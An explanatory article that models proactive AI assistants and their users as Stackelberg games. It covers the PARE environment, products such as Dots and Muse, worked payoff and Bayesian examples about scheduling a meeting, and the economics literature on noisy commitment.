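# Modelling a proactive AI assistant and its user as a Stackelberg game

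## Background: proactive assistants and games with a leader

A proactive assistant is an AI system that observes a user's actions and offers help without being asked. Most software, including chatbots, has always been reactive, doing nothing until somebody types or clicks. The designers of a proactive assistant have to decide when it should offer help, which is difficult because the right moment depends on what the user wants, and only the user knows this. It also depends on how people respond to offers, and perhaps on how they behave once they know the assistant is observing them.

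Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In one of its older models, the Stackelberg game, a leader moves or commits first, and a follower observes this and then responds. The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg developed the model in the 1930s to describe firms competing in a market. Researchers have recently applied it to assistants, with the user as leader and the assistant as follower. Users and assistants may not meet the model's conditions, so it helps to see first how those conditions work in a market.

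### Assistants that do not wait for a request

*Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between reactive and proactive assistants with an email from John proposing a time and place to meet. With a reactive agent, the user reads the email and then types an instruction to schedule the meeting. A proactive agent detects the email when it arrives, asks whether the user would like help scheduling, and books the meeting if the user says yes. Predicting what help a user wants can involve fairly intimate data. To build their training data, Lu and colleagues recorded keyboard and mouse input, clipboard contents and browsing.

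A second example comes from *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (PARE; Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test environment in which the user is the leader and the assistant is the follower. A user has left a shopping list half finished, and a roommate texts that they are out of soap. A proactive assistant adds soap to the list, while a reactive one does so only when the user asks.

The assistant asks before acting on John's meeting but adds the soap to the list without asking. Both count as proactive. A proposal is a plan that the assistant offers and carries out only if the user accepts it. Acting without asking saves the user a moment when the assistant guesses right, but the user has to fix the mistake when it guesses wrong.

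Products of this sort are now on sale. In September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, a ChatGPT feature that *Introducing dots* describes as “always-on agents”. On 2 December, OpenAI extended access from its $100 plan to subscribers paying $20 a month (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user lets them access. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the assistant notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago has dropped in price by $300. It checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. The user had not asked about the television, so this is a proposal in the sense just given.

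Meta launched a rival, Muse, three weeks before Dots. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that it “proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas”. Ortutay's (2026) Associated Press report, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, describes a slightly different kind of initiative, in which the user supplies the goal and Muse takes the initiative on the steps. For example, a person tells Muse about a goal such as a yearlong exercise plan, and Muse draws up a plan and starts carrying it out, opening a browser and filling in forms along the way.

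In the television case the user's wish for a refund is a hidden goal, meaning something that the user wants and knows about and that the assistant has to infer. In the exercise case the user has stated the goal outright. A model built around hidden goals therefore fits some of what these products do and not all of it. (These are the companies' own chosen examples, too. They show what the products are for, and say little about how often the guesses are right.)

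The idea of a proactive assistant goes back to the 1990s. In a 1994 article quoted in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab described agents that learn from the user and act as a “personal assistant”. She had already built some, including the calendar program in *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993). The program stored what its user did with each meeting invitation and compared new invitations with the stored ones. It predicted the user's next action from the closest matches and computed a confidence level. It made a suggestion only if its confidence was above a “tell-me” threshold, and acted without asking if its confidence was above a higher “do-it” threshold. Users set the thresholds separately for each type of action, so they could require more confidence for actions that were hard to undo.

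So the assistant could wait, propose or act from the start, and the meeting invitation was already the standard test case. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, by Horvitz at Microsoft Research, used it again, illustrating design principles with LookOut, a system for scheduling and managing meetings.

### Payoffs, policies and best responses

In game theory, a game is defined by its players, the actions available to each, what each knows when choosing, and their payoffs. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one player, with higher numbers being better. It can reflect money, time, annoyance or anything else the player cares about. A policy is a rule for what a player does after each history of observations. If a player chooses only once and has observed nothing, the policy is a single action.

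Take two firms that sell the same product. Firm 1 makes q1 units and firm 2 makes q2, and the more they make between them, the lower the price:

price = 12 − q1 − q2

Production costs nothing, so firm 1 earns q1 × (12 − q1 − q2) and firm 2 earns q2 × (12 − q1 − q2), where 12 − q1 − q2 is the price.

Suppose first that the firms choose at the same moment. If firm 1 expects its rival to make q2 units, it wants to make the product of q1 and (12 − q2 − q1) as large as possible. Those two numbers always add up to 12 − q2, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. Hence firm 1 should make

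q1 = (12 − q2) / 2

This is Firm 1's best response, the move or policy that is best for a player given what the other does. Firm 2's best response has the same form with the labels swapped.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing alone. Here the only Nash equilibrium is for both firms to make 4, which gives a price of 12 − 8 = 4 and earns each firm 16. If one firm made 5 while its rival stayed at 4, the price would fall to 3 and that firm would earn 15. If it made 3 instead, the price would rise to 5 and it would also earn 15.

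A Nash equilibrium need not be good for the players. If each firm made only 3, the price would be 6 and each would earn 18, which is more than they earn in equilibrium. But this outcome is not an equilibrium, because either firm could earn more by increasing its output while the other still made 3.

### One firm moves first

Now let firm 1 choose first, in full view of firm 2. The way to solve such a game is to start at the end. Whatever firm 1 has made, firm 2 sees it and makes its best response, (12 − q1) / 2. Firm 1 can work this out in advance. It puts the follower's response into the price:

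price = 12 − q1 − (12 − q1) / 2 = (12 − q1) / 2

Firm 1 therefore earns q1 × (12 − q1) / 2, which is largest when q1 equals 12 − q1, so its best choice is 6 units. A few of the leader's options show how its profit changes with the quantity it chooses.

| Leader makes | Follower responds with | Price | Leader earns | Follower earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 17.5 | 12.25 |
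| 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 6.25 |

The leader makes 6 and earns 18, and the follower makes 3 and earns 9. This is the Stackelberg equilibrium, the outcome when the leader chooses best while foreseeing the follower's best response. Zhang, Yue and Fang (2022), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance*, call the leader's strategy “the best response to the best response”. Their subject is regulators and AI companies, but the definition carries over to any leader and follower. Write x for the leader's choice and y for the follower's. For every x the follower picks the y that maximises the follower's payoff; call that choice y\*(x). The leader then solves

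maximise over x: leader's payoff at (x, y\*(x))

The follower's optimisation is nested inside the leader's. The leader has to know the whole function y\*(x), including the follower's responses to moves the leader will never make. In the table, the leader chooses 6 because it also knows what would have happened at 5 and 7.

When the follower has several equally good responses, the definition needs a rule for ties. Zhang and colleagues use the optimistic rule, which assumes the follower picks the tied response that is best for the leader. The pessimistic rule assumes the follower picks the one that is worst for the leader. The example of the two firms doesn't need a rule, because the follower has exactly one best response to each quantity the leader chooses.

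When players move in order, a Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that the follower would not carry out. Suppose firm 2 threatens to produce enough to push the price to zero if firm 1 produces anything. Firm 1 can then do no better than stay out, and firm 2 produces 6 units alone and earns 36. Each policy is a best response to the other, because firm 2 never has to carry out the threat. But if firm 1 did produce 6 units, firm 2 would earn nothing by carrying out the threat and 9 by producing 3 units. Reasoning backwards from the end of the game rules out such threats, because the follower must choose its best response to every move the leader could make.

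The leader earns 18 instead of 16 only if two conditions hold. First, the follower has to observe the leader's move. Suppose firm 1 makes its 6 units in secret and firm 2, expecting the usual outcome, makes 4. The price falls to 2 and firm 1 earns 12, less than the 16 it would have earned without trying to lead. Moving first doesn't help by itself, because the leader gains only when the follower sees its output and produces less in response.

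The leader must also be unable to revise its choice. Once firm 2 has settled on 3 units, firm 1 would do better to cut its output from 6 to 4.5, which would bring the price to 4.5 and firm 1's earnings to 20.25. A follower who expects this will not settle on 3. If both firms can keep adjusting in turn, firm 1 drops to 4.5, firm 2 rises to 3.75, firm 1 drops again to 4.125, and the two approach 4 each, which is what they would have produced with no leader.

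If only firm 1 can revise its quantity, and does so after seeing firm 2's final figure, firm 2 becomes the leader even though firm 1 announced first. Firm 2's quantity is now the one that is fixed and visible, so firm 2 should make 6, and firm 1 will respond with 3.

In game theory, commitment means fixing an action or policy that the other player can count on when choosing a response. Strictly, a player must commit in order to lead, and moving first is not enough. An irreversible action, such as making and shipping goods, commits a player by itself. Committing to a policy is harder because the follower needs some reason to believe that the leader will stick to it.

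Leading does not always give a player an advantage. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the Stackelberg and Nash equilibria coincide, as Zhang and colleagues note. In other games they usually differ, and under the optimistic rule for ties the leader does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium. The follower has no such guarantee, and in the market example its earnings fall from 16 to 9. Unlike the rivals in that market, a user and an assistant mostly share interests, so there is no reason to expect the follower to lose in the same way.

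### Choosing without seeing everything

The two firms know everything about each other except, in the simultaneous version, the current move. An assistant doesn't know what the user wants, so it doesn't know the user's payoffs. The standard model for this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which describes a single decision-maker acting over time on incomplete information.

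When a doctor treats a feverish patient, the infection is the hidden state, which the doctor cannot observe directly. The doctor's observations, such as a temperature or a blood test, depend on the state but can be misleading. The possible actions include ordering another test, prescribing a drug, or waiting a day. Rewards are numbers that score each step, here the patient's recovery minus the cost and discomfort of treatment. The model also needs probabilities for how the state changes after each action and for which observations each state tends to produce. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

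Since the doctor cannot see the state, the best available substitute is a belief, which is a set of probabilities over the possible states, revised after every observation. An assistant's belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to the user's possible goals. A good policy specifies an action for each belief. It has to account for both an action's immediate reward and what the action might reveal, because an action can be worth taking for its information alone. For example, the blood test doesn't treat the patient, but the doctor may need its result to choose a prescription.

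An assistant can be modelled the same way. The hidden state includes the user's goal, and the observations include taps, open apps and incoming messages. The assistant can wait, propose or act, and the rewards measure how much good its choice does. A proposal is somewhat like the blood test, because the user's yes or no is also evidence about the goal.

A user may well adapt to an assistant, for instance by leaving a list unfinished because they expect the software to complete it. An ordinary POMDP leaves this out because it treats the user as part of the environment, with fixed habits for the assistant to learn. In a game, the user is a second player who considers the assistant when choosing what to do. Nathani and colleagues combine the two in a Stackelberg POMDP, which has the hidden state of a POMDP and the order of moves of a Stackelberg game.

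### A meeting invitation

A small example, close to John's email, shows how the parts fit together. An email arrives that proposes a meeting, and the user knows whether they want to schedule or decline it. Before the user acts on the email, the assistant's belief is that the user wants to schedule the meeting with probability 0.6 and decline it with probability 0.4.

The assistant can help only by scheduling the meeting. It cannot write a polite refusal, so it cannot help when the user wants to decline. It can wait, schedule the meeting unasked, or propose to schedule it and leave the decision to the user. The user's payoffs are as follows.

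| The assistant | User wants to schedule | User wants to decline |
|---|---|---|
| waits | 0 | 0 |
| schedules unasked | +4 | −8 |
| proposes scheduling | +3 if the user accepts | −2 if the user refuses, −10 if the user accepts by mistake |

Waiting scores 0 because the user then deals with the email alone, as they would without an assistant. The other scores are gains or losses relative to that. Scheduling the meeting without being asked scores 4 when it is right and −8 when it is wrong, since the user then has to cancel and apologise to someone who thinks the meeting is on.

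A correct proposal has a slightly lower payoff than a correct booking made without asking, because the user has to read and answer it. If the user rejects an unwanted proposal, the payoff is −2 for the interruption. The lowest payoff is −10, when the user accepts an unwanted proposal without reading it properly and gets both the interruption (−2) and the wrong meeting (−8). The table includes this case separately because people do accept things they have not read. It has no entry for a user who rejects a correct proposal, which a fuller model would need.

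These numbers are illustrative, not measured, and a busy surgeon and a retired teacher would presumably fill in the table differently. The table shows only the user's payoffs. The developers choose separately what the assistant is built to maximise, and that may differ from what the user wants.

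## Setting the order of moves

In the payoff table for the meeting invitation, the value of a proposal depends on whether the user then accepts it, refuses it, or accepts it by mistake. So the model has to set the order of moves before anyone can calculate with those payoffs. Nathani and colleagues set the order by rule. In each turn of PARE, the user, as leader, acts first, and the assistant, as follower, sees that action and then acts.

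### The parts of PARE's model

PARE simulates a phone with apps for email, calendar, messages, shopping and so on. The user is a user simulator, a language model that plays the user in tests of an assistant. The formal model has seven parts:

M = (N, S, A, T, R, O, I)

N is the set of players, here the user and the assistant. S is the set of possible states of the phone. A state records which app is in front, which of its screens is open, the data in all the apps (contacts, emails, calendar events), and a limited history of recent events for each player. A contains a set of actions for each player. T gives the next state from the current state and both players' actions. T is normally deterministic, so tapping a contact always opens that contact, but Nathani and colleagues can add a chance that a tool fails. R holds the rewards, and O determines what each player observes.

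The last part, I, holds the instructions. The user simulator receives a goal in plain language, such as putting a meeting with Alice on the calendar, while the assistant receives only a general description of its job. The hidden goal enters the model through these instructions because the state doesn't include it. This works as long as the goal stays the same for a whole scenario. To model a user who changes their mind halfway, a designer would have to move the goal into the state.

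Nathani and colleagues build each app as a finite state machine, a set of screens with rules for how each action leads from one screen to another. The actions available to the user depend on the open screen. From the contacts list, the user can search, open a contact or create one, but must open a contact before editing it. To send a message, the user opens the messaging app, searches for the conversation, opens it and sends the text.

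The assistant doesn't go through screens. It can do the same job with two direct calls to the software, one to find the conversation and one to send. But the formal model allows it only three kinds of action:

assistant's actions = read data in any app, propose a task, or wait

None of them changes a calendar or sends an email. The assistant does such things in a separate mode, which the formal definition leaves out.

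### Observing, waiting for an answer and executing

The assistant starts in observe mode. It can look things up in any app, and it ends its turn by waiting or sending the user a proposal. In the experiments, the user gets one step per turn and the observing assistant gets up to five, so it can check an email, the calendar and the contacts between two of the user's steps.

Sending a proposal puts the assistant in awaiting confirmation mode. If the user refuses, it returns to observe mode. If the user accepts, it enters execute mode, where it can use every function of every app in the scenario for up to ten steps without further approval. When it finishes or finds the task impossible, it sends a message and returns to observe mode.

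*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division, in which a user may let an agent gather information but expect to keep control of decisions with serious consequences.

While a proposal is pending, the user has two extra actions, accept and refuse, but can also do neither and keep using the phone. According to the written instructions for the user simulator, accepting and refusing are always available. This contradicts the definition, and a simulator that followed the instructions literally might try to accept when no proposal is pending. A similar model should therefore include the assistant's mode and any pending proposal in the state, because otherwise two situations can have the same state but different legal moves.

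### The meeting invitation, move by move

In the story of John's email, the email arrives before either player moves. The user sees a shortened notification, and the assistant receives the full text. "The user moves first" therefore means that the user moves before the assistant, though an outside event can come before both. Nathani and colleagues' detailed example also begins with an incoming email, about the user's budget for an apartment.

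| Turn | The user | The assistant | Assistant's mode afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | opens the email app | reads John's email, finds the time free in the calendar, waits | observe |
| 2 | opens John's email | proposes to schedule the meeting at that time | awaiting confirmation |
| 3 | accepts | creates the calendar entry and reports that it is done | observe |

To do this alone after reading the email, the user would need six moves instead of one: go to the home screen, open the calendar, start a new event, enter a title, enter a time and save.

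If the assistant had made its proposal in turn 1, the user would have seen only the notification, and might well have ignored the proposal and opened the email to find out what it was about. Nathani and colleagues use almost the same case to explain premature proposals, and call the user's reaction "gathering context". The user may still answer later, but the experiments stop after ten turns, so some proposals never get an answer.

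In the table, the assistant makes its proposal in turn 2 and the user answers in turn 3. Within that exchange the assistant moves first and the user responds, although the model calls the user the leader. The full sequence of moves is simply

user, assistant, user, assistant, user, assistant ...

A conversation can be described as an assistant responding to a user if it is split into pairs that begin with the user, or as a user responding to an assistant if the pairs begin with the assistant. Both descriptions are correct, so turn order alone doesn't determine who leads in the strict sense. That depends on who commits and who chooses with the other's response in mind. An assistant deciding whether to propose something has good reason to think ahead to the user's answer, much as firm 1 thought ahead to firm 2's output.

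*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models a similar exchange, but with the human as leader and the helper as follower. The leader is a blind person who gives a command, such as crossing the road, and the follower is a guide dog that obeys or refuses. Only the dog can recognise harmful actions. Hornig and Mirsky point out that the follower makes the final decision about whether anything happens, which seems to give it more control than a follower usually has. In PARE, the user is in the dog's position because the user accepts or refuses the assistant's proposal.

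In the one-step version of the guide dog game, though, the dog can veto a command but can't choose a different one. If some command would reach the handler's goal, the handler gives it and the dog obeys, so the handler earns 1 and the dog earns 0. Similarly, a user can refuse to schedule John's meeting, but that doesn't get the assistant to suggest anything better.

### Why let the user start?

A proactive assistant can be the follower in this game, because an assistant that moves second is still proactive if nobody asked for its help. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes proactive systems by whether they make a choice while running, not by "whether the interface speaks first".

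One reason to have the assistant move second is that its move can then depend on what it has just seen the user do. Nathani and colleagues give this reason, writing that the assistant observes the user's behaviour before deciding whether to intervene. If the user opens John's email and starts typing a refusal, the assistant can take this into account and stay silent.

Seeing the other player's move can be a disadvantage. In the market example it cost firm 2 money, because firm 1 knew that firm 2 would respond and exploited this. A user has much less reason to exploit an assistant that is trying to help, so the extra information should usually benefit both.

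Another reason for the user to move first is that the user holds the goal. The user can start on it without learning anything from the assistant, while the assistant at the start has only its initial belief. This reason is partly an inference, because Nathani and colleagues write that users have unstated goals that the assistant has to work out from their actions, but don't argue from this that the user should move first.

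The case for having the user move first is weaker when an outside event already reveals a lot. John's email, for example, may be enough to justify a proposal before the user touches the phone. PARE can represent this case because either player may do nothing on its turn. If the user does nothing in turn 1 and the assistant then makes a proposal, the assistant has in effect moved first.

Nathani and colleagues believe that proactive assistants can be valuable if the human is the "sole point of control", and they give this as their reason for making the assistant ask permission before it executes a task. That is a reason for having proposals, but extending it to the order of turns is again an inference, and not a very good one. If the assistant moved first in every turn and still had to ask, the user would have just as much power to refuse. PARE protects the user by letting them answer after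 the assistant has moved.

### A machine that leads

In other models, the machine moves first. *Synergy Over Spiral* (Dhar and Saha, 2025) models a warehouse where a person collects items with the help of a cobot, a robot designed to work alongside people. Before each task, the cobot observes how tired the worker is and how much the worker trusts it. It then chooses a low or high level of help. Low help might mean just following the worker, and high help taking over the carrying. The worker sees this choice and then picks a normal or high level of effort.

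The worker's payoff is the reward for items picked minus a penalty for fatigue. The cobot's payoff is the same reward minus a penalty that applies only if the worker's fatigue passes a safety threshold. The cobot chooses its level of help by anticipating the worker's best response, so it is a leader in the strict sense. But it does this separately for each task and doesn't plan over the whole shift.

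Dhar and Saha simulated shifts of 50 tasks. In their first version, trust grew only when the worker's effort matched the cobot's level of help. Accepting help while keeping to a normal pace counted as a mismatch, so trust fell to zero and productivity was 50, the lowest possible. In the second version, trust grew whenever the help reduced the worker's fatigue cost. Trust then rose to about its maximum of 1, and productivity rose to 98.

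Dhar and Saha next added random disruptions, including failures by the cobot, and productivity dropped back to 50. Having the cobot offer high help for three turns after each serious failure raised final trust from 0.60 to 0.95, but productivity stayed at 50. No human workers took part, and Dhar and Saha didn't compare a cobot that leads with one that follows. The results mostly show how much the outcome depends on the rule for trust.

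It makes sense to model the machine as the leader when it has to choose first, the person can see its choice, and it knows enough to predict the person's response. Dhar and Saha's cobot can observe fatigue and trust directly, but a phone assistant can't directly observe the user's goal. If it had to move before the user did anything about John's email, it could rely only on its probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for the user's two possible goals.

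### Moves at the same time

A simultaneous game, like the one in which neither firm led, fits an assistant that works at the same time as the user. Suppose the user is typing a refusal to John while the assistant, which has approval for an earlier task, is sending him an acceptance, and neither has seen what the other is doing. Mirsky and colleagues mention this kind of difficulty, writing that an agent has to allow for delayed responses and for actions that may already be underway.

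In PARE, the user makes no move while the assistant is looking things up. Yet Nathani and colleagues instruct the assistant that the user is also acting "in the background" and that the assistant shouldn't wait too long, which fairly describes a real phone but not PARE's turn loop.

Turn-taking and simultaneous models are more closely related than they look. *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* (Gori, Nioche and colleagues, 2026) describes one round between a user and an assistant in four steps. Its model includes the state of the task and an internal state for each player, which can include what that player knows or believes.

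| Step | What happens | User's action | Assistant's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the user observes and updates their internal state | empty | empty |
| 2 | the user acts and the task changes | the user's choice | empty |
| 3 | the assistant observes and updates its internal state | empty | empty |
| 4 | the assistant acts and the task changes again | empty | the assistant's choice |

Gori and colleagues then turn this into a partially observable stochastic game, in which several players act at once, each sees only part of the state, chance can affect what happens, and each player has their own rewards. To do this, they include the number of the current step in the state and give a player who has nothing to do at that step an empty move, which has no effect. The game is formally simultaneous because both players submit a move at every step, but only one of them has a real choice at a time.

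Gori and colleagues cite Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020) for the rigorous version of this argument. *Agent Environment Cycle Games* proves that the equivalence holds in both directions. A simultaneous game can be played in sequence. For example, in a card game where everyone reveals a card at once, the players can instead put their cards face down one after another and turn them all over at the end. With N players this takes N + 1 steps, one for each player and one for the reveal.

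The equivalence means that either kind of notation can describe either kind of game, but the order of moves still matters. It changed how much each of the two firms in the market produced. *Rethinking Priority Scheduling for Sequential Multi-Agent Decision Making in Stackelberg Games* (2026) gives a small example in which both players choose their first action if one of them leads and their second action if the other leads. Gori and colleagues' conversion preserves the order because the assistant still observes in step 3, between the user's choice and its own. With face-down cards, by contrast, the players move in sequence but learn nothing before choosing.

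The four steps are useful to a modeller even without the conversion, because they show exactly when the task changes. In PARE's formal model, the state updates only after both players have acted. Taken literally, PARE's definition means that if the user saves a calendar entry and the assistant checks the calendar in the same turn, the assistant sees that the user saved something but reads the old calendar. In Gori and colleagues' model, the calendar has already changed when the assistant checks it.

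### Mistakes to look for

A common mistake is to end the game before the user can correct the assistant. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, found that earlier models of assistants that ask clarifying questions generally stopped once the assistant had acted. In their own model, the user moves first with a request, the players alternate, and in some versions the user can correct the assistant's action. When corrections took little effort, their assistant calculated that asking a question first often gave no benefit over acting and letting the user correct the result.

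If a model leaves out corrections, every wrong guess is final, and asking looks better than it is. One test is to lower the penalty for correcting the assistant. If that never changes whether the assistant asks or acts, the model probably leaves out the user's reply. The same mistake would make the payoff table for John's meeting unusable, because the payoffs of +3, −2 and −10 would be indistinguishable if the game ended with the proposal.

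Mistakes can also hide in the time indices. Nathani and colleagues' first equation gives the assistant's plan at turn t. Another of their equations gives the user's action at turn t. In words, they are:

assistant's plan at t = function of (its own observations and actions up to t − 1, the user's actions up to t − 1, events at t)

user's action at t = function of (the user's own observations and actions up to t − 1, events at t)

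Neither equation contains the other player's move at t, so, read literally, they describe a simultaneous game. But in the full definition in Nathani and colleagues' appendix, the assistant acts after making an observation that depends on the state and the user's action. The text around the first equation also has the user acting first, so the intended order is clear and the indices are probably just imprecise. Still, a programmer who implemented the equation as printed would get an assistant that is always one move behind and might propose scheduling John's meeting just after the user had declined it.

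Their second equation has a similar problem. It adds the actions of an accepted plan to the assistant's record at turn t, when the assistant proposes the plan, but the user can't accept it before turn t + 1.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses two symbols for the robot's belief, so its formulas show who has observed what. The paper studies assistance games, in which a human and a robot share one payoff but only the human knows what it is. The robot's belief is b_t at the start of a time step and b_t⁺ after it has seen the human's action in that step. The human's policy uses b_t, while the robot's policy uses b_t⁺ and the human's current action.

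The code may not follow the order in the model either. Terry and colleagues found this problem in Cleanup, a widely used test environment in which agents clean a river with beams that stop at the first dirty tile. Researchers treated the agents as moving simultaneously, but the software processed them one at a time in a fixed order. In one arrangement, the first agent's beam cleaned a nearby tile, and the second agent's beam then passed over it and cleaned a tile further away. When the agents' numbers were swapped but their positions and actions stayed the same, the far tile stayed dirty. The bug went unnoticed for years. A quick check is to swap the order in which the code handles the players, which should change nothing if the game is truly simultaneous.

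Rewards can also be credited to the wrong move. In PARE, the user accepts a proposal one turn after the assistant makes it, and the model computes rewards at the end of each turn. The reward for a good proposal in turn 2 therefore arrives in turn 3, when the assistant is already creating the calendar entry. If a learning method credited each reward only to the assistant's action in the same turn, it would reinforce creating the calendar entry, and the assistant would not learn when to propose.

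## Specifying what each side observes

The order of moves fixes when each player can look. A modeller must also specify what each player sees, and this is what O does in PARE's list of parts. It contains an observation function for each player, which is a rule that turns the current situation into what that player sees of it:

user's observation = function of (state)

assistant's observation = function of (state, the user's latest action)

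The extra input in the second line is what lets the assistant follow.

### The two observation functions in PARE

Nathani and colleagues let the user see the open screen, the actions available on it, any pending proposal, and shortened notifications like those on a real phone. The assistant sees each action the user takes, the full text of every notification, and the user's answer to a proposal. For John's email, the two players have the following information.

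| | The user has | The assistant has |
|---|---|---|
| John's email, on arrival | the sender and subject line | the full text |
| The other player's moves | proposals and messages | every action |
| Data in the apps | whatever is on the open screen | anything it looks up |
| The user's goal | full knowledge | only what it can infer |

The user doesn't see the assistant's background reading. In turn 1 of the story, the assistant read John's email and checked the calendar, but nothing on the user's screen changed. When the assistant waits, the user can't tell whether it found nothing worth proposing or didn't look.

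The formal definition doesn't list lookup results among the assistant's observations. These results depend on what the assistant chose to look up, so a fuller definition would add the assistant's last action as an input.

### More about the email, less about the goal

Suppose John's email suggests Thursday at 3 and the user's notification shows only "John: Thursday?". In turn 1 the assistant knows the proposed time and that the user's calendar is free then. The user knows neither, but knows that they have been avoiding John for a month, which the assistant does not know.

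A proposal can tell the user something new, because "John suggests Thursday at 3, and you are free" contains more than the notification did. But a user who hasn't read the email can't check the proposal against it, so a proposal in turn 1 may be premature. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found with simulated users that text written by third parties can also sway what an assistant proposes.

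PARE simplifies the user's side by giving the user simulator a goal before it opens the email. A real user may decide only after reading what John wants. In turn 1 such a user has no goal yet, so the assistant can't infer one by watching. The assistant's 0.6 is then a forecast of what the user will want, though the arithmetic is the same.

### Inferring the goal from one action

Once the user has read the email, their next action is evidence about their goal. Suppose a user who wants to schedule the meeting opens the calendar first with probability 0.8, and a user who wants to decline opens it first with probability 0.3, perhaps to check for a conflict. Otherwise, the user opens a reply first.

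The assistant should revise its belief using Bayes' rule. Its starting belief that the user wants to schedule is 0.6, so out of 100 such emails, it expects the user to want to schedule in 60 cases and decline in 40.

| | Opens the calendar | Opens a reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to schedule | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Wants to decline | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Of the 60 cases in which the user opens the calendar, 48 are cases of wanting to schedule. In probabilities,

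belief in "schedule" after the calendar = (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.8

belief in "schedule" after a reply = (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.3

To see what this is worth, let the assistant only wait or propose, and let the user always answer a proposal correctly. A wanted proposal scores 3 and an unwanted one scores −2, so at belief b a proposal has the expected value

3b − 2(1 − b) = 5b − 2

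Waiting scores 0, so proposing is better whenever the assistant's belief is above 0.4. An assistant that doesn't watch has a belief of 0.6, so it always proposes and scores 1.0 on average. An assistant that watches proposes when it sees the calendar, for an expected score of 2.0, and waits when it sees a reply, because proposing then has an expected score of −0.5. It sees the calendar 60% of the time, so its average score is 0.6 × 2.0 = 1.2.

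Watching therefore raises the average payoff by 0.2 points per email. Over 100 emails, the assistant avoids 28 unwanted interruptions, which saves 56 points, but fails to offer help on 12 emails where the user wanted it, which loses 36. An assistant that knew the user's goal for certain would average 1.8 points per email, so this one observation provides a quarter of the possible gain.

The calculation leaves out the loss in value from the delay. A user who has opened the calendar has already made two of the six moves needed to schedule the meeting without help, so a proposal at that point saves less work. If the delay reduced the value of a wanted proposal from 3 to about 2.6, the assistant would do no better by watching first than by proposing at once.

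### When the assistant misreads the action

In PARE, the software passes each action to the assistant exactly. An assistant that works from screenshots can misidentify the action. If it mistakes either action for the other 20% of the time, a user who wants to schedule appears to open the calendar with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and a user who wants to decline appears to open it with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. By Bayes' rule, the assistant's belief that the user wants to schedule is about 0.73 after the user appears to open the calendar and 0.44 after the user appears to reply.

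Both are above 0.4, so the evidence changes the assistant's belief but not its decision to propose. The assistant earns 1.0, the same as it would earn without watching.

The gain shrinks steadily as the error rate rises. With error rate e, an assistant that proposes only after an apparent calendar earns 1.2 − 1.4e, which falls to 1.0 when e is about 14%. Above that rate, it should ignore the action and always propose. An assistant that doesn't know its error rate would keep relying on what it sees. At an error rate of 20%, it would earn 0.92, less than the 1.0 it would earn by always proposing.

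### Bagwell's result on noisy observation

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that a first mover loses its advantage if the follower observes its move with even slight noise. A simplified version of the market shows why. Suppose firm 1 can make 6 or 4 units and firm 2 can make 3 or 4. Each cell gives firm 1's earnings and then firm 2's.

| | Firm 2 makes 3 | Firm 2 makes 4 |
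|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 makes 6 | 18, 9 | 12, 8 |
| Firm 1 makes 4 | 20, 15 | 16, 16 |

If firm 2 sees firm 1's output perfectly, firm 1 leads and earns 18, as before. Now suppose firm 2 gets only a report of firm 1's output, and the report is wrong 1% of the time. In an equilibrium where firm 1 always makes 6, firm 2 would treat a report of 4 as an error and still make 3. But firm 1 would then rather make 4 and earn 20, so always making 6 can't be an equilibrium. The only equilibrium without randomising is for both firms to make 4, as if neither had led. The same argument works for an error rate of one in a million.

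Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding mixed strategies, in which a player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. They showed that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg equilibrium when the noise is small.

In the cut-down market with a 1% error, firm 1 makes 6 with probability 0.99 and 4 with probability 0.01. A report of 4 is then as likely to be a mistake as to be true, so firm 2 does equally well with either of its quantities. If it responds to such reports by making 3 about 49% of the time, firm 1 also does equally well with either of its quantities, and neither firm gains by changing. Firm 1 earns about 17.97, close to the leader's 18. This works only if the noise is fairly small. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed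 the equilibria for Bagwell's own payoffs and found a high-commitment equilibrium when the signal is right at least three quarters of the time.

The game therefore has several equilibria, and theorists disagree about which one to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a selection theory that selects the equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome. In *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, Schlag and Oechssler (2001) instead simulated players who learn or evolve, and almost all of their learning rules led to the outcome with no first-mover advantage.

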